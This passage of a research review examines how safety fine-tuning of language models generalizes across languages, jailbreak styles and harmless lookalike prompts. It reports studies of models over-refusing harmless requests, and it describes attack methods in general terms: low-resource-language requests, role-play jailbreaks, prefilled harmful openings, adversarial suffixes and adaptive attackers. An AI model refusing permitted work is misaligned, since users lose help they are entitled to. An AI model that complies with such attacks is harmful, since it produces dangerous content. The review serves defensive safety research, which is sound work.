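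| Slovak | 12.15% | 3.63% | 2.43% | 13.54% | 0.71% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 2.09% | 7.43% | 19.80% | 1.47% |
| Lithuanian | 15.40% | 3.41% | 4.93% | 8.21% | 0.29% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 6.16% | 5.64% | 7.50% | 1.13% |

On the 70B model, the English pairs worked well in the six widely used languages, with a recovered share of 1.01 (author's calculation). The share was 0.93 in the other six languages and lowest in Slovenian, at 0.81. English examples restored most refusals even in Slovenian, but the repaired model still gave harmful answers to one in five Slovenian requests.

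Training on pairs in all 12 languages closed the gap, but that training set was also twelve times as large as the English one. The extra data probably isn't the whole reason, because when Krasnodębska and colleagues used 17,334 pairs in the six widely used languages, six times the English set, the attack success rate in Slovenian was still 11.14%.

The 8B model's results look much better but need more caution. In the six less widely used languages, its average ASR after English training was 3.3%, compared with 18.5% for the original chat model. Recovery of the original model's behavior can't explain an ASR so far below the original's. The comparison is also inexact because the 8B model without refusals was NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a community release whose name suggests it had changes beyond the removal of refusals.

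One possible reason is that the training made refusals more likely in general. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal. The study checked for side effects with a multilingual exam and short writing tasks, but it did not test for over-refusal.

Another possible explanation is that the 8B model switched to English. A model that has practiced refusing in English may be more likely to refuse once its answer begins in English. After the English training, the share of the 8B model's answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always answered in the user's language. Making the 8B model answer in Slovenian and measuring the attack success rate again would test this explanation.

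The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training on Latvian, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.07% in Latvian and 35% in English. After training on English, the ASR in Latvian was 6.16%, so English refusals worked slightly better in Latvian than Latvian ones did. The same was true for Lithuanian, but for Czech and Slovenian, training on the language's own examples worked better. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Language Barrier* that safety training in languages with little data improved models only minimally.

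None of these 12 languages is among the world's hardest cases. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish as low-resource, meaning that models have seen little Polish text. But *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classes it as high-resource because it makes up more than 1% of a large web archive. That paper's low-resource group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, which each make up less than 0.1% of the archive.

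### Languages missing from the training data

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested a wider range of languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They trained models on safety data in 44 languages and tested them in 60, 16 of which were new. The training data combined refusals, answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general instruction data (73.5% of the mix). A round of DPO followed. Mixing safety data with general data resembles replay, but the safety data covered many languages, not just English.

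The table covers harmful requests translated from HarmBench and harmless requests built from the same sentence templates, excluding English. The author calculated the over-refusal averages from the figures for each language.

| Model | Languages | ASR before | ASR after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 43 in training | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
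| | 16 new | 11.0% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 in training | 16.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| | 16 new | 16.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 43 in training | 24.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 22.1% |
| | 16 new | 15.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 14.1% |

The refusals clearly carried over to the new languages. Over-refusal increased only a little on Apertus and Llama, so general caution is probably not the main cause there. Olmo became both safer and more cautious in the new languages.

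Some of the new languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian. Basque has none, yet Llama's ASR in Basque fell from 29.2% to 1.5%, while its over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 10.7%.

The averages don't show some failures in African languages. Apertus gave harmful answers to 12.4% of Zulu requests before training and 9.7% afterwards, even though the training data included Swahili, a related language, where the rate fell from 13.9% to 1.4%. In Yoruba, which was also in the training data, the rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, but over-refusal rose from zero to 27.3%. The over-refusal rates for single languages are rough because some are based on few usable answers. Human raters also agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable.

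Olmo's results also show why over-refusal needs testing outside English. After the first stage of training, before DPO, Olmo's over-refusal rate in English was unchanged at 10.3%, but its average rate in the other languages had risen from 2.7% to 28.4%.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared English-only safety data with English data plus translations. They updated under 1% of each model's weights, chosen for their role in refusal. For Gemma-2-9B, they averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

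| Safety data | Translated AdvBench | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80% | 12.32% |
| English only | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| English and other languages | 0.19% | 2.29% |

English data alone produced most of the improvement here. It did much worse on Qwen3-8B, where the attack success rate on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, was 23.39% with English data and 8.29% with the multilingual data. How well English examples generalize therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

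Miao and colleagues report XSTest over-refusal rates only for the multilingual version. The rate fell slightly on Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on Qwen. These figures don't show whether English-only training made the models refuse harmless requests more often in Bengali or Swahili.

### A shared refusal mechanism is not enough

If a model refuses through the same internal mechanism in every language, then repairing that mechanism with English examples should repair it in every language, and testing the other languages might seem unnecessary.

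Two 2025 papers support the premise that refusal carries over between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* describes experiments that take the refusal direction (the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests) from English and remove it while the model handles harmful requests in other languages. It also tests directions from three other languages. Aziz and colleagues summarize the result as showing that refusal directions transfer across safety-aligned languages. In *Turning the Spell Around*, a weight change derived from either English or Arabic prompts raised refusal in both languages, by amounts that varied between models.

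But the claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses, and developers have the least reason to worry about these. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The model treated Belarusian much more like English than like Bashkir or Tajik, both internally and in its behavior.

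A model can also use a shared mechanism to refuse requests in different languages and still comply with many harmful ones. Miao and colleagues located connections between neurons that contributed to refusal both in English and in another language. When they replaced those neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on translated AdvBench rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections left it at 31.2%. The shared connections therefore account for some of the refusal behavior, but even with them intact, the model complied with nearly a third of the translated requests.

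Their analysis of training makes the missing condition explicit. Let $L_o$ be the loss on refusals in another language, which is lower when those refusals are more likely. For a small training step, its change is approximately

$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\left(\langle g_o, g_{\text{en}}\rangle + \alpha \lVert g_o\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_o$ are the gradients for English and the other language on the shared weights, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to training data in the other language. With English data alone, $\alpha$ is zero, and the other language benefits only if the product of the two gradients is positive. This requires them to point in similar directions, which sharing the weights doesn't guarantee.

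Miao and colleagues suggest that a language with little pretraining data, such as Nepali, may depend more on safety examples in that language. Their test gives this little support. When they left Nepali out of Gemma's safety data, the attack success rate on MultiJail still fell from 13.65% to 2.86%. When they left out Bengali, the rate fell less, from 13.02% to 7.30%. Nepali may have benefited from the other languages in the data, so the result doesn't show that English alone would have been enough.

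### Failure to refuse and failure to understand

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have either missed the harm or recognized it and answered anyway. In one Korean example from Miao and colleagues, the model clearly understood the request, because it advised against creating malicious code before explaining the steps.

Aziz and colleagues tested refusals in 23 languages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they were not refusing at random.

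The researchers then computed a direction for harm from the ten high-resource languages and measured how far each request's activations lay along it. In most languages, including several where the model seldom refused, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, and many didn't reach the range where the model usually refuses. Adding more of the direction to the activations brought back many refusals, but the model still answered some requests, which suggests that a weak signal isn't the only problem.

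This is good evidence that the models detect some harm in these languages, but weaker evidence that they understand the requests. A model could recognize that a Khmer sentence is about weapons without understanding what the user wants to do with them, and that might be enough for the sentence to score higher than a harmless instruction on another topic. Comparing harmful and harmless requests about the same weapon would be a better test.

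The result suggests that replay should include at least a few examples in each language that matters. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to set a threshold, then strengthened or removed the harm signal depending on which side of the threshold a request fell. In the low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened to 54.5 percentage points, from about 34 without the intervention (author's calculation). For Qwen and Gemma, a threshold set only on high-resource languages also helped, while Llama benefited from examples in the target language. This method changes activations while the model runs, so it is untested whether 32 replayed examples would help as much.

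Poor understanding can also make a model look safer than it is. Shen and colleagues found that models gave both harmful and irrelevant answers more often in low-resource languages. An irrelevant answer normally counts as a failed attack, so ASR can fall because the model misunderstood the request. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that a model's ability to match sentences with their translations predicted how well English training against toxic text carried over to other languages. The study covered only languages with high or moderate amounts of data, and toxic text is a different problem from refusal, but the result makes it plausible that language skill limits transfer.

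Work on Hausa raises the opposite problem, in which a model refuses because it can't understand the request. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) concludes that current methods transfer the boundary between refusing and answering more easily than the language skill needed to apply it well. It would help separate the two failures if testers asked the model to restate each request before they scored its answer, and if the same test included harmless requests in Hausa.

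## Safety examples with and without jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak hides a harmful request inside text meant to prevent a refusal, such as a role-play, a set of invented rules or a long fictional scene. Models trained to refuse direct requests often comply when only the tense or layout changes, so jailbreaks should be an even harder test. A developer choosing examples for a replay buffer therefore needs to know whether plain harmful requests are enough or whether to include jailbreaks too.

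Most of the evidence comes from initial or additional safety training, not from replay alongside a new task. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers attacked their models. Some used a fixed collection of jailbreaks written in advance, while others used an adaptive attacker that revises its prompts to suit each model. A model can do well on a fixed collection merely because the prompts resemble its training data.

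### Plain requests, jailbreaks or both

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the most complete comparison, though only on fixed collections. It fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model, which had no safety training, on 300,000 general instructions without refusals, plus up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The full WildJailbreak set had 50,000 examples each of plain harmful, plain harmless, jailbreak-style harmful and jailbreak-style harmless requests. Language models wrote the jailbreaks by applying two to seven tactics to each plain harmful request, drawing on about 5,700 distinct tactics collected from real chat logs. Each jailbreak was paired with the refusal written for the plain request.

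In the table, the HarmBench prompts are plain requests, and DAN is a separate set of jailbreaks built from human-written templates. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

| Safety examples in training | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Over-refusal, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
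| Plain, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Both styles, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples and their harmless counterparts eliminated 97% of the harmful answers to plain requests but only 19% of those to WildJailbreak's jailbreaks (author's calculation). It worked better against JailbreakTrigger, a set of simple template jailbreaks, raising the refusal rate from 60.0% to 79.8%. Training on jailbreak-style examples instead gave almost the same rate, 80.0%. So learning to refuse plain requests carries over to simple jailbreaks, but mostly not to elaborate ones.

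Transfer from jailbreaks to plain requests was also incomplete. Models that rehearsed only jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts still gave harmful answers to 20.8% of plain requests. Every harmful jailbreak they rehearsed contained a harmful request, so a model that had learned to identify and refuse that request should also have refused it without the jailbreak. These models must have relied partly on the style of the jailbreak. The over-refusal figures support this, since models that rehearsed jailbreaks without the harmless counterparts refused more than half of the harmless prompts in that style.

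Adding harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the jailbreaks reduced ASR on DAN from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though all the added examples had helpful answers. One explanation is that when every jailbreak-style prompt in training gets a refusal, the model can succeed by recognizing the style, which is less useful on jailbreaks in a different style. The harmless examples make style an unreliable cue, so the model has to rely on what the prompt asks for. However, DAN may not be entirely new to the model, because the chat logs that supplied the tactics could include similar templates.

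This result adds to the concern that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer taught their models to comply with jailbreaks, because only its harmless prompts were written in the style of a jailbreak. No mixture in the table limits that style to harmless prompts.

Adding more plain refusals doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested their models on fixed sets of jailbreaks as well as past-tense questions. With 5,000 plain refusals in training instead of 800, the 8B model's attack success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on jailbreaks collected online, and from 84% to 92% on requests that use persuasion. The larger training set also had 30,000 ordinary instructions instead of 2,500, which may have made the model better at following all instructions, including harmful ones. Results on the 70B model were mixed.

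As with past-tense questions, reasoned refusals of the same requests worked much better. For the 8B model, the attack success rate was 4% on the online jailbreaks and 44% on persuasion. A buffer of plain requests can therefore protect against some jailbreaks if its answers are more than stock refusals.

### Jailbreaks that already work on the model

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) describes safety training on the jailbreaks that most often worked on the model about to be trained. The researchers gave 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sampled 64 answers to each. Three automatic judges voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the share of harmful answers was the prompt's difficulty score. The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that had produced both harmful and safe answers, and used one of the model's safe answers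 to each prompt as the training target.

They then trained one version of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. They trained two more versions on the same jailbreaks, alternated with equal numbers of harmless jailbreak-style prompts. All the tests used fixed collections of prompts. Where the table gives two over-refusal figures, the first is for WildJailbreak and the second is for WildGuardMix, a related collection by many of the same researchers.

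| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | WildGuardMix ASR | Over-refusal, jailbreak style | Over-refusal, plain style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

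When trained without harmless prompts, the model refused almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. It also refused more ordinary harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues trained a control model on the same number of plain harmless prompts. It refused jailbreak-style prompts only 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the starting model did, so fine-tuning itself explains little of the increase.

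The harmless prompts undid part of this damage, but also part of the safety gain. On WildGuardMix, the model trained on the hardest jailbreaks and harmless prompts was barely safer than the starting model, and the random version was slightly less safe. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept more of the safety gain, and its ASR on WildGuardMix fell from 6.5% to 1.8% in the hardest-half version. It also refused more harmless prompts than the 8B model.

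Gupta and colleagues say the mixed versions better balance safety and over-refusal. That is reasonable compared with training on jailbreaks alone, but whether they improve on the starting model depends on how much a wrong refusal matters. On WildJailbreak, the hardest-half mixture lowered ASR by 6.4 points and raised over-refusal by 26.6 points, which is an improvement only if a wrong refusal matters less than about a quarter as much as a harmful answer (author's calculation).

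Harmless counterparts were much more effective in *WildTeaming at Scale*, where they reduced over-refusal on jailbreak-style prompts from 54.4% to 1.6%. Those models were trained on 50,000 of these counterparts, compared with about 1,200 here, and began without any safety training. Either difference could explain the larger effect. Gupta and colleagues did not train a version on plain harmful requests, so their results bear on which jailbreaks to rehearse but not on whether plain requests would have been enough.

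### Attack styles and topics left out of training

If each new style of jailbreak needed its own examples, a replay buffer could never cover them all. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to new styles with Egida, a collection of 2,949 harmful requests that they combined with about 20 attack styles. The training and test sets shared no topics or attack styles. Training covered topics such as violent crime, cybercrime and harassment, while the test covered illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health. They chose the test styles partly because these had worked best on the original models.

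They then used DPO on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, training each to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one it had given. The success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the Qwen 7B model, which kept improving steadily with more data.

The researchers also varied the number of attack styles in training from one to 12 and the number of topics from one to six. Greater variety helped in some cases but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. This is encouraging for replay because it suggests that some of what a model learns from a few jailbreak styles applies to others. Because the split changes topic and style together, the results can't show which kind of transfer is harder. The models' original safety training may also have already covered the test topics.

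General caution might explain some of the transfer. On OR-Bench, refusals of harmless requests stayed fairly stable in three of the models but rose above 20% in the 70B Llama model with close to 4,000 examples. OR-Bench mainly tests questions that sound toxic, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the most over-refusal on harmless prompts in the form of a jailbreak. So the three stable models may also have become more cautious in a way that OR-Bench would miss.

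Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend against mixing harmless data into safety training, because every mixture they tried gave a higher ASR. This doesn't necessarily contradict the WildJailbreak results, because the harmless data was different. They added general preference data, which doesn't train a model to distinguish harmless jailbreak-style prompts from harmful ones. They also based the recommendation on ASR, which doesn't measure the main benefit of harmless examples.

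### Safety in the first few words

Stock refusals may protect poorly against jailbreaks because of where in the answer they take effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few words. Their reasoning starts from the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, which is a product:

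$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The model then refuses when asked plainly, but it would still complete the harmful answer if something got it past the first token.

The evidence fits this account well. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On prewritten harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models differed greatly from those of their base versions at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, ASR rose from near zero to 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it reached 57.0%.

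The reverse experiment also worked on the Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model continues an apology with a refusal because that is how such sentences usually continue, which is a further reason to doubt that the forced apologies in Guo and colleagues' experiment revealed surviving knowledge of harm.

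The account implies that replaying a buffer of formulaic refusals mainly trains the opening words. After a stock apology, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. Such replay would raise the refusal margin $m(x)$, which is defined at the first token, and could bring ASR on plain requests to zero. It would do much less to stop a harmful answer that had already begun. Most tests in replay studies let the model choose its own first words, so they can't detect this weakness.

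The account could also explain why small repairs work. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most. If the damage is concentrated there, a handful of refusals may be enough to reverse it. The researchers used the same idea to protect models without any safety examples, by penalizing large changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 3.2% with this penalty and 23.4% without it. Accuracy on GSM8K was also lower with the penalty, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

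To train Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer, the researchers fine-tuned it on 256 safety examples, along with ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them. Half the time, the training answer in a safety example began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful response and then switched to a refusal. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer in testing, the attack success rate was between 2.8% and 4.5%, depending on the opening's length. A replay buffer could include examples like these, which contain no jailbreak prompts.

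More varied answers might also help. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training toward one fixed refusal made other forms of refusal less likely, while training to match all of a teacher model's probabilities made them more likely. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. Training changed these models' probabilities throughout the assessment, not just at the opening. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' reasoned refusals worked better than plain ones.

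The account covers how models behave but not whether they detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes stopping partway through a harmful answer, inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and reading the model's activations there. The activations signaled harm more clearly the further the answer had gone. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer while still representing it as harmful, and better training could use that representation.

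### Attackers who adapt to the model

The WildJailbreak comparison, Gupta and colleagues' mixtures and the transfer results on Egida all use fixed collections of prompts. Adaptive attacks can give very different results for the same model. Wang and colleagues also tested PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers. Their 8B model with reasoned refusals had an ASR of 4% on the online jailbreaks but 68% under PAIR. With plain refusals, the ASR under PAIR was 96%.

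Adding an instruction about role-play before each request reduced the 68% to 14%. But the instruction was written after most of the successful attacks were found to use invented roles or scenarios, so an attacker who could adapt to it might do better.

The training that Qi and colleagues used to extend safety beyond the opening of a response also left the model partly vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. It lowered the attack success rate from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. These remaining rates were several times the rate when they only supplied the opening of a harmful answer.

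The most promising adaptive result comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks that worked on a model even though it refused the plain versions, then trained the model to answer each jailbreak with its refusal of the plain version. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowered the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test used a fixed mix of familiar and new jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse substantially more harmless prompts.

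Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the training and used an adaptive attacker. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, writes its own answer $y$ to a jailbreak $\tilde{x}$. The starting model, $\pi_T$, then scores each token of that answer as if it had received only the plain request $x$:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

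Training reduces this difference. The method resembles logit distillation, except that the two models see different prompts and the answers come from the model in training instead of a fixed buffer. The researchers trained the models on jailbreak versions of 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on 100 others. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, rewarding it for drawing out harmful answers. The defended models resisted about 99% of the time.

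This is the best evidence here that rehearsing jailbreaks can protect against an attacker that adapts to the defense. However, the attacker was a 7B model with a fixed amount of training, so a stronger or more persistent one might succeed more often. The paper is also inconsistent about how well ordinary supervised training on the same jailbreaks worked. According to the abstract, this training stopped 87% of attacks, but according to the introduction, 87% got through. The advantage over ordinary supervised training could therefore be modest or very large. Han and colleagues also don't list refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts among the metrics for the jailbreak experiment, so greater caution could account for some of the resistance.

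## Refusals that spread to harmless requests

A model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program). Its safety examples probably never mentioned Python, so the refusal is generalization that has gone too far. Replaying safety examples during sequential fine-tuning had this side effect, and harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks drew even more refusals. If the same mechanism spreads refusals to both new harmful requests and harmless ones, a developer needs to know what drives it.

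Several research groups have tested this by varying the training data. They mostly started from base models or models whose refusals other developers had removed. Their results therefore show how safety examples create over-refusal, but are only indirect evidence of what happens when a developer replays those examples to a chat model.

### Too many safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2023, when they fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the models much less harmful. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Those 2,000 examples were one-eleventh of the training data, the same share that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado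 later used for replay.

Standard tests did not detect this problem. LLaMA's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000 of them. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model refused harmless requests because its training data contained too few that look dangerous.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer base models, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca instructions. After training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 7% of harmful requests, but it refused 21% of XSTest's safe prompts and 41% of OR-Bench's harmless ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers to 28% of harmful requests and still refused 27% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a model can over-refuse even while it remains fairly unsafe.

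During the early and middle stages of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10%. Nothing in the wording of the hurricane request suggests harm, so some of the early change in refusals looks like general caution.

### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Lu, Xu and colleagues explain the spread with a standard approximation for a single small training step. Suppose the model trains on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$. The change in its log-probabilities for the first token of the answer to a different prompt $x'$ is roughly

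$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ records how the loss on the training example depends on each token's score, so training moves the scores in the opposite direction. $K$ translates that movement into a change in the scores for $x'$, and $A$ converts scores into log-probabilities. The middle term is

$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

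where $z$ is the list of token scores and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Its entries are large when the same weights affect the scores for both prompts. Training on a refusal to one harmful request then makes refusal more likely for other requests that the model processes in a similar way, whether or not they are harmful.

To test this, the researchers measured the size of $K$ among 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It was high between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes and stayed high throughout safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently does little to teach the model that the two groups differ.

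The measurement has some weaknesses. The size of $K$ doesn't include its sign, so a large value shows that one prompt affects another, but not that it makes refusal more likely. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes both came from XSTest, whose harmful prompts serve as contrasts to its safe ones, so similar wording could account for much of the result. The lookalikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, which is hard to explain if the measure mainly reflects apparent harm.

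A second experiment gives the account better support. Before safety training, the researchers trained each model to give harmful prompts and lookalikes different internal activations at a middle layer, which reduced $K$ between the two groups. If similarity causes over-refusal, the same safety training should now produce less of it. The table compares this method with ordinary safety training and a version that only added lookalikes and helpful answers to the training data. PHTest is a set of 3,269 machine-written harmless prompts.

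| Model | Training | ASR | OR-Bench over-refusal | PHTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety examples only | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| | Activations separated first | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety examples only | 5% | 66% | 20% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 5% | 47% | 17% |
| | Activations separated first | 6% | 29% | 9% |
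| Llama-3-8B | Safety examples only | 7% | 41% | 15% |
| | Lookalikes added to the data | 9% | 41% | 15% |
| | Activations separated first | 9% | 15% | 10% |

Separating the activations lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 to 37 points while ASR hardly rose, as the similarity account predicts. But the model also received direct information in the extra stage about which prompts were harmful, so it may have learned something useful about harm that $K$ does not measure. On everyday instructions, however, an automatic judge favored the two larger models trained with this method over their ordinary safety-trained versions only about 46% of the time.

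### The refusal sentence and the reason for it

The formula also suggests that the way answers begin matters. If a thousand safety examples all begin with "I'm sorry", a thousand training steps raise the score of the same first token. Answers that begin in different ways spread the effect over many tokens, so no single opening becomes much more likely on a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

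*Refuse without Refusal* is the most detailed test of the answer's form. The researchers took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection and separated each answer's refusal sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, from its reason, such as a warning that counterfeiting is illegal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca instructions plus the safety examples, whose answers contained only the refusal sentence, only the reason, or both. A reason-only answer still doesn't provide what the user asked for, but it contains no explicit refusal.

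They then increased the number of safety examples to 2,048. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. MaliciousInstruct is another set of plainly harmful requests. In the last column, higher is better.

| Safety examples | Form of the answer | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, MaliciousInstruct | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
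| | Both | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| 512 | Sentence only | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| | Reason only | 2% | 4% | 75% |
| | Both | 1% | 1% | 37% |
| 1,024 | Sentence only | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| | Reason only | 3% | 1% | 71% |
| | Both | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| 2,048 | Sentence only | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| | Reason only | 2% | 0% | 70% |
| | Both | 0% | 1% | 35% |

With the refusal sentence alone, the share of safe prompts that the model answered fell from 48% to 16%. With reasons alone, it stayed near 70%, and the model refused harmful requests almost as reliably. Results were similar on harder tests. In the runs with 256 examples, the average attack success rate across HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SorryBench was 20% with reasons alone, 25% with the refusal sentence alone and 21% with both.

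The other models also answered more safe prompts when they learned from reasons, but the effect of adding examples was less clear. Only Llama's answer rate stayed flat as examples with reasons were added. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding examples lowered the share of XSTest prompts answered by 11 points with either form, from 31% to 20% with sentences and from 65% to 54% with reasons. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the share fell by 33 points with sentences and 18 with reasons.

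The decline may come from the growing share of safety examples in the mix as well as their growing number. The researchers seem to have kept the Alpaca data at 1,024 instructions, so the safety share rose from 20% to 67% (author's calculation). In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, over-refusal rose as the share of ordinary conversations fell. A run with 2,048 refusals among 8,192 instructions would show how much of Llama's decline comes from the share alone.

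The judge's strictness also affects the size of the gap. It counted an answer to a harmless question as a refusal if it contained any apology or disclaimer, even if useful advice followed. In one example, a model apologized for being physically unable to score a football goal and then explained how to shoot. Models trained to begin with an apology are likely to lose more points under this rule. For the Llama model trained on reasons, a more lenient judge raised the share of harmless questions counted as answered from 71% to 81%, but the paper gives no comparable figure for models trained on the refusal sentence.

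#### Why the opening matters

In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, moving the sentence from the start of the training answer to the end, while keeping the same reason, raised the share of safe XSTest prompts the model answered from 39% to 60%. The content of the training answer barely changed, so the difference must come mostly from the sentence's position.

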